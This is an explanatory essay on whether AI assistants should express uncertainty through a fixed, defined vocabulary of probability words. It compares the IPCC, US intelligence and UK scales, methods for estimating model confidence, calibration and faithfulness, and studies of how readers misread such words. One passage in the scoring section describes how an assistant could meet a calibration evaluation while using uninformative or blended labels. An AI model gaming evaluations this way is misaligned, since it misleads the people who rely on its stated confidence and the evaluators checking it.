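# Should AI Assistants Use a Fixed, Standardized Vocabulary for Uncertainty?

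## What is a fixed uncertainty vocabulary, and how would an assistant use one?

A fixed uncertainty vocabulary, or uncertainty lexicon, is a closed list of probability words, each with a published range of probabilities called its band. A probability word is a word or short phrase that conveys how probable something is, such as "likely", "almost certain" or "a remote chance". For example, American intelligence analysts may use "likely" only for chances between 55% and 80%, and readers can look up that range. Ordinary hedges, the wider family of wordings that weaken a claim ("I think", "it may be that"), have no published ranges.

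AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, systems that learn to produce text from large amounts of existing text. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, note that such systems mostly express doubt in everyday words rather than numbers. The proposal is that an assistant should use a fixed list of perhaps seven words whose meanings anyone can check. Software would estimate how probable the model's claim is and express the estimate in one of those words.

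The idea grew out of a misunderstanding in American intelligence. *Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964), an essay in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes a 1951 estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. A senior reader at the State Department took the phrase to mean much lower odds, and when Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%. Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a chart of eleven phrases, then cut it to five: "almost certain" (93%, give or take about 6), "probable" (75%, give or take 12), "chances about even" (50%, give or take 10), "probably not" (30%, give or take 10) and "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take 5). Some colleagues laughed at the chart, others attacked it as false precision, and Kent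 gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary.

### Three official scales

Institutions later adopted such lists. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) set out the scale of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science for governments. The *Summary for Policymakers* (Allan, Arias and colleagues, 2021) kept the same scale for the Sixth Assessment. That is still the latest finished assessment, since the first draft of the next physical-science volume went to expert review only in August 2026 (IPCC, 2026). American intelligence analysts work under Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. British analysts use the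 Probability Yardstick, whose current form appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| IPCC | United States (ICD 203) | United Kingdom (Probability Yardstick) |
|---|---|---|
| virtually certain: 99–100% | almost certain, nearly certain: 95–99% | almost certain: ≈95% to <100% |
| very likely: 90–100% | very likely, highly probable: 80–95% | highly likely: ≈80% to ≈90% |
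| likely: 66–100% | likely, probable: 55–80% | likely, probable: ≈55% to ≈75% |
| about as likely as not: 33–66% | roughly even chance, roughly even odds: 45–55% | realistic possibility: ≈40% to <50% |
| unlikely: 0–33% | unlikely, improbable: 20–45% | unlikely: ≈25% to ≈35% |
| very unlikely: 0–10% | very unlikely, highly improbable: 5–20% | highly unlikely: ≈10% to ≈20% |
| exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% | almost no chance, remote: 1–5% | remote chance: >0% to ≈5% |

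The IPCC also allows "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%) where they fit.

The three columns are different scales, though they share so much wording that a reader could easily take them for versions of one. Placing three probabilities on each scale shows the difference.

| Probability | IPCC | ICD 203 | UK yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | about as likely as not; also "more likely than not" | likely | likely |
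| 0.77 | likely | likely | no word |
| 0.85 | likely | very likely | highly likely |

None of these numbers counts as "likely" on all three scales, whose ranges for that word overlap only from 66% to about 75%. At lower probabilities, the choice of scale can change the tone of a judgement. A 40% chance is "unlikely" to an American analyst, a "realistic possibility" to a British one and "about as likely as not" to an IPCC author.

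The vocabularies differ in structure as well as in where their boundaries fall. The IPCC's ranges nest inside one another. "Likely" runs from 66% to 100%, so it covers everything that is "very likely" or "virtually certain". An outcome with a probability of 0.97 is correctly "more likely than not", "likely", "very likely" and "extremely likely", because each of these terms sets only a minimum probability. That suits the way climate scientists often use "likely". For example, when Allan and colleagues give 0.8°C to 1.3°C as the likely range of human-caused warming up to 2010–2019, they mean a probability of at least about two in three that the true figure lies inside that range. Mastrandrea and colleagues add that the boundaries are "fuzzy".

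In ICD 203, adjacent bands share endpoints, so exactly 80% is both "likely" and "very likely". The British yardstick deliberately leaves six gaps of five points each between its bands. Read literally, it has no word for 30% of the scale, including an exactly even chance. Defence Intelligence (2023), the Ministry of Defence organisation that developed the first yardstick in the early 2000s, explains that a continuous scale would give "a false impression of accuracy". The UK government gives the same reason for using words rather than numbers, since most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data. Mastrandrea and colleagues instead instruct climate authors to prefer a numerical range or a full probability distribution to any of the words where the information allows.

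All three bodies also rate the evidence for a statement separately from its probability. For example, a fair coin has only a 50% probability of landing heads, but the evidence for that probability could hardly be better. The IPCC and the intelligence agencies call this evidence rating "confidence". Mastrandrea and colleagues base it on the quality of the evidence and the agreement behind it, using five levels from "very low" to "very high", and tell authors not to read it as a probability. The British ratings are high, moderate and low.

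ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers might confuse them. The IPCC doesn't allow "about as likely as not" to express ignorance. Kent had reserved the word "possible", with no modifier, for that purpose. An assistant that has nothing to go on would need some equivalent, because no band on a probability scale means "no idea". Researchers who study language models use "confidence" differently, for the probability that an answer is right. The term "internal confidence" avoids this clash. It means an estimate, taken from the model itself, of the probability it assigns to its own claim.

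### From the model's estimate to the reader's

For an assistant's lexicon to work, software has to estimate the model's internal confidence in a claim, find the band that contains the estimate, and put that band's word into the answer. The reader then has to translate the word back into roughly the same probability. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that performs the three software steps for short factual questions.

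Their procedure relies on repetition. They put each question to a model ten times and took one of the answers, say that Woody Allen directed a certain film. A second model judged which of the other nine contradicted it. The internal confidence in a claim *a* is then

C(*a*) = 1 − (share of the other answers that contradict *a*),

so two contradictions out of nine give about 0.78. Next they looked the figure up in a table of nine bands, where "likely" covers 0.55 to 0.70, "quite likely" 0.70 to 0.80, "very likely" 0.80 to 0.90 and "certain" everything above. For 0.78 the table gives "quite likely". Either another model worked the phrase into the sentence or a template added it at the end. Finally they trained the original model on answers of this kind to several thousand questions, so that it would learn to produce the right hedge without ten attempts at every question.

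The estimate itself can be unreliable. Agreement among repeated answers measures how stable an answer is, and a model that has learned a widespread error may repeat it ten times out of ten. Small samples are also noisy. If the true rate of agreement is 0.77, ten independent samples give a standard error of √(0.77 × 0.23 / 10), or about 0.13, which is enough to move a claim from "likely" to "very likely" on the American scale. Asking the model how sure it is takes less computation, but *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that the reply may reflect a learned style of communication more than the model's knowledge.

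Finding the band for a probability is mechanical when the bands meet without overlapping, as they do in the table of Eikema and colleagues. The official scales are harder to apply. The British yardstick has no word for 0.77, ICD 203 has two bands for exactly 0.80, and the IPCC scale has four correct terms for 0.97. The designer must add a rule, such as rounding to the nearest band or taking the narrowest one that fits. That rule becomes part of what the words mean, but readers will not find it in the official table.

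A model that chooses its own probability words may choose ones that don't match the probabilities. Petridis and colleagues gave 19 models random numbers from 0 to 100, asked for a fitting probability word, and then asked in a separate query what number that word stood for. Most models mapped numbers and words consistently in both directions, but for a few the match was no better than chance. A fixed vocabulary also requires the model to use the same word each time the same probability comes up. This conflicts with good prose style, since writers learn to vary their phrasing. A model that treats "likely", "probably" and "I would expect" as interchangeable is no longer using the fixed vocabulary. A lookup table outside the model can choose the word instead, provided that the model does not then soften or strengthen it in the surrounding sentence.

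The reader may never have seen the table. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews experiments in which people inferred a higher chance from the same word when the event was common rather than rare, or when its consequences were severe.

Converting an estimate into a word loses information even when the assistant picks the right word and the reader interprets it correctly. Suppose the estimate is 0.77, the word is "likely", and the reader knows the table and takes the middle of the band. The reader would infer 67.5% under ICD 203 and 83% under the IPCC scale. The largest possible error for such a reader is half the width of the band, which is 12.5 points for ICD 203's "likely" and 17 for the IPCC's. More words would allow narrower bands, but Kent abandoned the eleven-phrase chart partly because the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. The same objection applies to an estimate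 from ten samples with a standard error of 13 points.

### The chance of an event and the chance of being right

An assistant can use "likely" in two senses. "Rain is likely in Porto tomorrow" gives the chance of an event in the world. "The theatre likely opened in 1887" is about a fact that is already settled, but the assistant may have the year wrong. Much of the research on language models deals with the second sense. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), for example, models received a multiple-choice question and their own earlier answer, then rated that answer using a list of ten phrases from "no chance" (0–0.1) to "almost certain" (0.9–1.0). "Likely" meant a 0.6 to 0.7 chance that the answer was correct.

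Human analysts use one scale for both statements of fact and predictions. The UK government applies its yardstick to the likelihood "that a statement is true" as well as to the likelihood of events. Kent's 1964 essay opens with a briefing officer who says that an airfield is "almost certainly" military, which somebody knows for a fact, and that its owners will "probably" extend the runways, which they may not have decided yet. The same words work for both because they express how strongly the analyst believes something.

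Counting agreement among a language model's answers captures only one of the two senses. Suppose a coin is weighted to land heads 70% of the time, and a model is asked to predict the next toss. To be right as often as possible, it should answer "heads" every time. Ten samples then agree completely, the estimate of internal confidence is 1.0, and the lexicon assigns its strongest word to an event with a 70% chance. If the model is instead asked for the probability of heads, the right answer is 70%. When all ten samples give that answer, the assistant can correctly say it is almost certain that heads is likely. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) draws the general distinction between the distribution of a model's responses and the chances of events in the world. Even a system optimized only for accuracy can report those chances truthfully when the task is to report a probability.

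An assistant therefore has to make clear which sense it intends, because "I think rain is likely" could be a forecast with a polite opening or a forecast about which the assistant has real doubts. Kent noticed the same ambiguity in "we believe it likely". If "we believe" and "likely" each stood for 75%, strict multiplication would give 56%. Kent's solution was to read "likely" as the odds and "we believe" as mere modesty. That works for an analyst who has only one probability in mind, but an assistant that repeats a weather forecast from imperfect memory has two: the chance of rain in the forecast, and the chance that it remembers the forecast correctly.

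### Calibration and faithfulness

Calibration is how closely an assistant's stated probabilities match how often claims given those probabilities prove true. Faithfulness is how closely the certainty its wording conveys matches its internal confidence, whether or not the claim is true. An assistant can achieve either without the other.

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions about the birthplaces of minor painters and calls every answer "likely", which in ICD 203 means a 55% to 80% chance. Seventy answers prove right, so the wording is calibrated. But on every question, repeated sampling produced the same answer 95 times in 100, which put the assistant's internal confidence at 0.95. The phrase faithful to that confidence was "almost certain", which means a chance of at least 95%. It would have been badly calibrated, because only 70% of the answers were right.

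Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, turned faithfulness into a score. For an answer that contains *n* claims,

F = 1 − (1/*n*) Σ |D(*a*) − C(*a*)|,

where C(*a*) is the internal confidence in a claim and D(*a*) is its decisiveness, the probability that someone would give the claim from the wording alone. If the middle of the band stands in for D, "likely" scores 1 − |0.675 − 0.95|, or about 0.73, in the painter example, and "almost certain" scores 0.98. The score falls when a model hedges a claim on which its samples agree, and equally when it states flatly a claim on which they conflict. Because the sum runs over separate claims, an answer can earn a high score by stating a politician's nationality outright and hedging the year of birth.

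Faithfulness applies to a single answer, while calibration can only be measured over many. Improving them also requires different methods. Eikema and colleagues train a model only to match its hedges to its internal confidence, without changing its knowledge. Even if this training worked perfectly, a model with high internal confidence in the wrong birthplaces for the painters would still label those answers "certain".

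Calibration depends on the lexicon as well as on the model. If 95 of the 100 answers about painters had been right, "likely" would have been calibrated on the IPCC scale, where the term covers probabilities up to 100%, but too cautious on the American and British scales.

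## Who wants assistants to have one, and why?

The clearest call for defined probability words in the field of AI concerns human writers. In August 2024, a participant in the AI safety debate proposed that researchers who study how to prevent AI systems from causing harm adopt the IPCC's terms when they write about risk, especially in position papers and texts for the public. The participant compared AI safety with climate science because both fields deal in probabilities, both are controversial, and many lay critics of both are sincerely confused about what the experts claim. The IPCC's terms had also been used in a heated debate for some thirty years.

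The proposal conceded that a plain number is often better. It also addressed the objection that the IPCC's scale is too coarse at its ends. "Virtually certain" covers 99% to 100%, so the term doesn't distinguish a one-in-a-hundred chance of failure from a one-in-a-million chance. For estimates that extreme, it recommended giving figures.

Another suggestion was to print the figure directly after the term, as in "a delay is likely (70%)", instead of attaching a table of definitions. This helps readers who have never seen the table. It also makes the closed list optional, because the figure fixes the meaning whichever word is used. An assistant that followed this convention would really be reporting a number, with a word to make it easier to read. Unlike a researcher who has already settled on 70% before writing "likely (70%)", the assistant would first need a reliable way to estimate the figure.

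Several research groups have built fixed lists into language models, but as tools for training or measurement. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, Eikema and colleagues' method, uses its nine bands to turn a number into a hedge. Earlier, *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (2022) showed that GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, could learn to attach a level such as "90% confidence" or "high confidence" to its answers. The levels corresponded to well-calibrated probabilities, and the model remained moderately calibrated on questions unlike those in training. *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty* (2024) starts from the complaint that models give no sign of doubt when they make mistakes. All this work bears on whether a fixed vocabulary is feasible, but publicly promising what an assistant's words mean is a separate step.

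Some researchers would personalise uncertainty wording instead of standardising it. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* reports that models' verbal expressions of uncertainty are extremely variable, depend on the conversation and the subject, and are inconsistently calibrated. These findings could also be used to argue for a fixed lexicon, but the paper recommends work on more human-like communication, including wording tailored to the user. That conflicts with a lexicon, which would require all users to learn the same terms.

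### What developers ask for

The *Model Spec* (2025) describes how OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version's "Express uncertainty" guideline, OpenAI told the assistant to mention doubt whenever doing so would or should influence what the user does. The assistant was to be more explicit the greater the uncertainty and the worse the consequences of an error. It was to use conversational language and avoid percentages and confidence intervals unless a user or developer asked for them.

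The guideline offered sample phrases for three situations: "I don't know" when the assistant had no leading guess; "I think", "I believe" and "It might be" when it had a guess with a decent chance of being wrong; and "If my sources are correct" when the reason for the doubt might matter to the user. OpenAI didn't assign a probability range to any of these phrases, so "I think" could mean a chance of 55% or of 90%. Unlike a probability word, "If my sources are correct" shows the user what to check.

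OpenAI used a pair of examples to show how the assistant should apply this guideline. A hash is a string of characters that a program computes from a text, and models can rarely work one out unaided. The hash of "hello" is widely published online, so the assistant could state it directly, and adding "if I remember correctly" counted as a minor fault. The model had not memorised the hash of "gremlin", so OpenAI recommended that the assistant admit uncertainty and suggest a dedicated tool. A wrong answer introduced by "I believe" broke the guideline, and a wrong answer without a hedge was worse.

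OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec. Its *Model Release Notes* list an update of August 18, 2026 that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". On October 29, OpenAI announced a reorganisation around five values in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of these values, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, and the revision retires much of the detailed style guidance. The 2025 phrases are therefore evidence of OpenAI's approach but not necessarily its current rules. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged the new one similar to the old in philosophy and practice, which suggests that it did not add a table of defined words, since that would have been a conspicuous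 change.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) details the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its assistant, Claude. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, a commentary on it, lists "calibrated" among the forms of honesty that Anthropic wants, alongside "truthful" and "transparent". Calibration requires an assistant's expressed confidence to match how often it is right, and an assistant could achieve this with percentages, a fixed vocabulary or well-chosen ordinary phrases.

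Neither company is known to prescribe probability words with published numerical ranges. Under OpenAI's 2025 Spec, however, developers could set such a vocabulary themselves. The "Express uncertainty" guideline had the lowest level of authority, so other instructions could override it, and it expressly allowed developers to ask for numbers. A firm that built a research tool on OpenAI's models could have told the assistant to follow ICD 203.

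### One meaning across models and versions

The way assistants express themselves changes often. OpenAI updated the style or tone of ChatGPT's everyday "Instant" models four times between February and May 2026. It described the February version as "more measured and grounded in tone". An update in early March cut down on both caveats and "overly declarative phrasing". Users could also get answers from more than one model in the same conversation. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 in March, existing conversations continued on its successors. Paying users who reached their limit on one model received answers from a smaller one.

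Users who have learned that "I think" usually introduces a good guess may have learned it from a model that has since been replaced. A lexicon would protect them, because an update could change the tone of an answer without changing what "likely" means.

A lexicon fixes which word goes with which probability, but each model still estimates the probability itself. Suppose two models both use "likely" for estimates between 0.55 and 0.80, and each gives a hundred claims a probability of 0.70. If the first is well calibrated, about 70 of its claims will be true, but if the second is overconfident, perhaps only 50 will be. Both models have used the word as defined, yet a user who trusts it equally from both will trust the second too much. A developer would have to test each new version on questions with known answers, and correct its estimates where necessary, before users could expect "likely"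 to be equally reliable across versions.

Rival developers would also have to choose the same scale, since the official scales often use different words for the same probability. If two assistants used the same words for different probabilities, they could confuse users more than ordinary hedges do, because ordinary hedges don't look like technical terms.

### Scoring an assistant's claims

If an assistant writes "I think the bridge opened in 1932" and the bridge opened in 1934, the assistant has broken no rule, because nobody has specified how often "I think" may be wrong. Evaluators can measure what share of such claims are true, but they need a published probability range for the phrase to compare that share with.

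Take an assistant that uses the IPCC's "very likely", which means a probability of 90% to 100%. An evaluator checks 200 claims that it has labelled this way and finds that 160 are true, a rate of 80%. The usual approximation for a 95% interval, the range of underlying success rates that fit such a result reasonably well, is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *p* is the observed rate and *n* the number of claims. Here that gives 0.80 ± 0.055, or about 74% to 86%. The whole interval lies below 90%, so the assistant has broken its own definition. If each claim had really had a 90% chance of being true, a result this poor would occur less than once in ten thousand trials.

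If the evaluator has only 20 claims, of which 16 are true, the rate is again 80%, but the interval runs from about 62% to 98%. An assistant whose claims each had a 90% chance of being true would get 16 or fewer right about 13% of the time. The evaluator therefore cannot tell from these data whether the assistant has kept to the definition.

Larger faults take fewer claims to detect. If the observed rate is 80%, slightly more than 60 claims are enough to put the interval below 90%. At 85%, it takes about 200. Testing a seven-word list with 200 claims per word would take 1,400 claims, and the developer would have to repeat the test whenever an update might have changed the estimates. The formula also assumes that the claims are independent. If an assistant took 50 of its 200 claims from one unreliable website, they could all be wrong together, and the evaluator would learn much less from the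 sample than its size suggests.

ICD 203 defines "very likely" as 80% to 95%, so the same 160 true claims out of 200 would fit that definition. Without a published table, a developer could wait for the results and then choose the definition that makes them look better.

An assistant can pass an evaluation based on a fixed table without using the table's words well. Suppose it labels 200 claims "very likely" on the American scale, when half have a 65% chance of being true and half have a 99% chance. On average, 82% will be true, which is within the range for "very likely" even though no individual claim's probability is. The IPCC's scale is easier to evade because its ranges are nested. An assistant could call every well-established fact "more likely than not" without breaking the definition, which sets only a minimum of 50%. An evaluator would have to reward informative words as well as permissible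 ones.

Percentages are easier to score than words. An evaluator can compare a stated 92% directly with the outcome, while "very likely" could mean 91% or 99%. The wish to score assistants' estimates is therefore a reason to use any expression with a defined probability, whether a word or a number. To be the better choice, a fixed vocabulary needs some advantage over numbers, such as being easier to read.

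An assistant can also score well when readers misunderstand it, because the evaluator compares its words only with the facts. Suppose that 188 of the 200 "very likely" claims are true, or 94%, which satisfies the IPCC definition. One of them is that a house has no structural damage. A buyer who takes "very likely" to mean about 70% may pay for a second survey that a correct reading would have made unnecessary.

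### A target for training

Developers train their models to follow these documents. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was training its models to align with the Model Spec, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented tests of how well models follow it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* says the constitution plays a crucial role in training. If the instructions about uncertainty are vague, what the model learns can be vague too.

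The 2025 Spec ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The order is sensible, but it doesn't determine when the assistant should hedge. Let *g* be the value lost by hedging an answer that is right, and *h* the value saved by hedging one that is wrong. If *p* is the probability that the answer is right, and the assistant is going to answer, it does better without a hedge when

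*p* × *g* > (1 − *p*) × *h*, or equivalently *p* > *h*/(*g* + *h*).

If *g* and *h* are equal, the assistant should drop its hedges when its answer is more than 50% likely to be right. If an unhedged error is bad enough to make *h* four times *g*, the threshold is 80%, and at nineteen times it is 95%. The ranking implies only that *g* and *h* are positive, so it fits all of these thresholds, and two teams could follow it and train assistants that hedge very differently. The ranking also treats all hedges alike, so it gives a model no reason to distinguish a 60% guess from a 90% one.

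A lexicon replaces the single undefined threshold with several defined ones and separates probability from consequences. In the formula, higher stakes raise *h* and so the threshold, which means an assistant might state a film's director flatly but hedge a drug dose even if it was equally sure of both. That is often good advice to the user, but the hedge then reflects both probability and stakes. With a lexicon, "likely" would express the same probability in both answers, and the assistant would have to explain the danger of a wrong dose in a separate sentence.

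The target is easier to define than to check. A grader can tell from one answer whether its language is conversational, but to judge whether "likely" was the right word, the grader needs either an estimate of the model's internal confidence or the outcomes of many similar claims. A developer that adopts a lexicon still has to choose between these methods. The first trains faithfulness, while the second trains calibration, but only on subjects for which the developer has enough reliable answers.

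### Terms that some readers already know

Climate scientists and intelligence analysts already use probability words with defined meanings. This is a strong argument for a standard vocabulary in an assistant used inside an American intelligence agency. Its readers have the table of definitions at hand and follow the same standard in their own reports, so an analyst could compare the assistant's draft with a colleague's without translating between vocabularies. Of the four arguments, only this one addresses the last step of the chain, where readers turn the word into an estimate.

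It depends on the assistant using the scale that the reader knows. Suppose an assistant that follows ICD 203 estimates a 40% chance of a shipping delay and tells a climate scientist that the delay is "unlikely". On the IPCC scale the word means at most 33%, so knowing a technical definition leads the scientist to underestimate the risk. A British intelligence analyst would make a similar mistake. A general-purpose assistant serves all these people, and far more who have never seen any of the scales.

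Professional readers may also expect more than a probability term, because their institutions rate the evidence as well. An assistant that borrows only the probability scale leaves that rating out. A climate scientist who reads "very likely" in an IPCC report knows that a team of authors weighed the published research and that outside experts reviewed the draft, whereas an assistant may base the same term on ten samples from a single model.

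## Do readers understand defined probability words as they were defined?

Readers usually don't, unless the range appears right next to the word. Psychologists have tested this on the IPCC's scale and on those of intelligence agencies. In most of these studies, participants read sentences from official reports and estimate the probability each was meant to convey, and the researchers count how many estimates fall inside the official range.

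### Readers of the IPCC's sentences

*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) describes a study of 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students. Each read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report, such as one stating that heat waves will "very likely" become more frequent. For every sentence, they gave a best estimate of the intended probability, then the lowest and highest values they thought the authors could have meant.

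One group saw no definitions. Another saw the IPCC's table and could reopen it at any time by clicking a button. In two further groups, a numerical range followed the probability word in every sentence, either the IPCC's own range or a narrower one inside it.

In the two groups whose sentences had no numbers, 53% of the best estimates fell outside the IPCC's band, compared with 41% when the sentences included numbers. Participants also gave lowest and highest values. For the four main words ("very likely", "likely", "unlikely" and "very unlikely"), only 6% of these ranges lay entirely inside the band without the table, and 13.5% with it.

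A quarter of the participants took "very likely", which the IPCC defines as above 90%, to mean less than 70%. Without figures in the sentence, the median estimate was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". With figures, the medians were 24% and 17%. Without figures, 64% of participants put some of the words in the wrong order at least once, compared with 50% when the sentence included them.

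Budescu and his colleagues repeated the test in 2012 with a sample that was representative of the American population, according to Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014). These readers did much worse than the Illinois volunteers. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports that 21% of best estimates fell inside the band when readers had no definitions, 19% when they had the table and 30% when the range was in the sentence. On average, readers took "likely" to mean 54% and "unlikely" to mean 44%, although the IPCC's bands for the two words are at least 33 points apart.

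A much larger study followed in 2014, which Budescu later summarised for an IPCC meeting on communication. As Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, describes, the team collected almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. Fordham University, where he works, puts the number of countries at 24. Participants read eight IPCC sentences. Half of the design reproduced the IPCC's own practice, with words in the text and a table elsewhere, and the other half put the range in the sentence. The share of best estimates inside the official band was:

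| Word | IPCC band | Table available | Range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| very likely | 90–100% | 19% | 37% |
| likely | 66–100% | 38% | 48% |
| unlikely | 0–33% | 37% | 43% |
| very unlikely | 0–10% | 16% | 32% |

Printing the range roughly doubled the success rate for the two extreme words. But most participants who read "very likely" with "greater than 90%" beside it gave an estimate outside that range. They were asked what the authors meant, so they either did not take in the figure or did not accept it as the authors' meaning.

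### Readers of intelligence reports

Wintle and colleagues tested whether readers understand American intelligence terms better. They recruited 924 members of the public, just over half of them in Australia, and showed them eight statements from published American intelligence reports, including one that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. They randomly assigned each participant to see the probability words in one of four ways: alone, with a link to the ICD 203 table, with a tooltip (a small box that shows the range when the cursor rests on the word), or followed by the range in brackets.

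The next table compares the experiments by the share of readers' best estimates that fell inside the official band. For the 2009 experiment, the first figure combines readers who had the table of definitions with those who did not.

| Readers | Scale | No definition | Table available | Range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Illinois, 2009 | IPCC | 47% (combined) | | 59% |
| United States, 2012 | IPCC | 21% | 19% | 30% |
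| 24 countries, 2014 | IPCC | not tested | 27% | 40% |
| Mainly Australia, 2019 | ICD 203 | 59% | 64% | 82% |

The tooltip did about as well as the table, at 65%. In every experiment, putting the range in the sentence helped far more than putting it in a separate table. But how well readers did depended heavily on which scale was used. Readers given no definitions of the American intelligence terms did better than readers in 24 countries who saw the IPCC's ranges in every sentence.

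Wintle and colleagues attribute part of this gap to the IPCC's nested bands. A reader who sees "likely (greater than 66%)" may wonder whether the term stops at 90%, where "very likely" begins. They cite an experiment by Harris and colleagues in which readers came closer to the intended meaning when they saw both ends of the range, as in "66–100%", than when they saw only ">66%". The samples and subjects also differed, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the scale.

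Agreement scores also depend on the measure used. Wintle and colleagues' main measure divided the overlap between the participant's range and the official one by the total span of the two. If a reader thinks "likely" means 60% to 75% and the official range is 55% to 80%, the overlap is 15 points and the total span is 25, so the score is 60%, even though the reader's whole range falls within the official one. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, reanalysed the data with a measure that divides the overlap by the width of the reader's own range, which gives this reader 100%. The average score rose from 32% to 51% for the word alone and from 66% to 82% for the word with its range in brackets, and the ranking of the displays stayed the same.

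### Why readers miss the band

Readers tend to interpret defined probability words as closer to 50% than scientists intend, so they underestimate the chance of outcomes scientists consider nearly certain and overestimate the chance of those scientists have nearly ruled out. Budescu's 2014 study found this pattern in all 25 samples. Fordham University reports that the vast majority of readers took "very likely" to mean around 70%.

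Some of this pull towards the middle occurs because the probability scale has endpoints. The IPCC's band for "very likely" extends to 100%, so an estimate can miss it only by being too low. If people vary at all in how they read the phrase, their average has to fall below what a perfectly informed reader would give.

Whether readers seem too cautious also depends on where an institution places its bands. In Wintle and colleagues' main experiment, readers took "likely" to mean 73% and "unlikely" to mean 29% on average, slightly further from 50% than the centres of the ICD 203 bands (67.5% and 32.5%). Measured against the centre of the IPCC's band for "likely", 83%, a reading of 73% would count as too cautious. For the strongest words, readers' estimates were closer to 50% than either institution's definitions. Budescu told Verma, Howgego and Padma, writing for SciDev.Net, that people's beliefs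 about the subject also influence their estimates.

Averages don't show how much readers differ. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a research review, reports that individuals are fairly consistent in how they interpret a word, although some studies dispute this. One person may always take "likely" to mean at least 50% and another at least 75%. In Wintle and colleagues' data, the standard deviation of best estimates was about 13 points for "likely" and 21 for "unlikely".

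If readers don't see a word's definition, this variation between them limits how many will read the word as defined. Moving the defined band can correct an average error, but it doesn't reduce the variation. Suppose that readings follow a bell curve. For "likely", with a standard deviation of 13 points, a band 25 points wide, like the one in ICD 203, captures about 66% of readers at best, when it is centred on the average reading. For "unlikely", with a standard deviation of 21 points, the maximum for a band of this width is about 45%.

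Most people don't look at the table, though it ought to solve this problem by giving every reader the same definitions. In the 2014 study, participants opened the table about one time in eight. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, 47% of those with a link to the table clicked it at least once, and those who did consulted it for an average of two statements out of eight. In the tooltip group, 46% reported using the tooltip, although the instructions pointed it out.

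Even readers who used these aids improved only moderately. On Wintle and colleagues' original measure, average overlap was 44% for people who had opened the table and 49% for those who had used the tooltip, compared with 66% for ranges in brackets. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on food risks, warns in its *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* that probability words alone can cause significant misunderstanding, and that access to a table reduced it only slightly in the earlier IPCC research. EFSA nevertheless recommends an adapted version of the IPCC's scale.

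### What "unlikely" suggests besides a number

Readers can get the probability right and still draw the wrong conclusion from the word. "There is a small chance of flooding" draws attention to the flood, while "flooding is unlikely" draws attention to its absence. Psychologists call this property directionality and can measure it by asking people to complete a sentence such as "It is unlikely that the area will be flooded, because ...".

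*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments on the effect, with 4,150 participants. In one, 481 British residents judged climate forecasts that used either "it is unlikely" or "there is a small possibility". The two phrases conveyed nearly the same probability, 24% and 19% on average. But 97% of the "unlikely" group chose a reason why the event would not happen, such as the area being far from the river, compared with 20% of the "small possibility" group.

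The wording also affected whether participants thought a climate scientist, whom they imagined using one of the phrases in a round-table discussion, agreed with the others. Of those who read "unlikely", 48% thought the scientist disagreed and 22% thought the scientist agreed. Of those who read "a small possibility", 22% thought the scientist disagreed and 47% thought the scientist agreed.

The participants looked at a chart of sea-level projections and chose a value to complete the sentence. Sixty per cent of the "unlikely" group picked a rise that none of the models had produced, compared with 11% of the other group. Many readers apparently take "unlikely" to describe outcomes outside the evidence, whereas a climate scientist may use it for an outcome that several models predict.

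In a later experiment, 802 British adults read an IPCC statement about warming of 3°C and estimated how many climate scientists out of 100 would agree with it.

| Wording | Scientists thought to agree, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| It is unlikely that warming will reach 3°C | 42 |
| There is a small probability that it will | 59 |
| There is a 10–33% probability that it will | 62 |
| It is likely that it will not | 40 |

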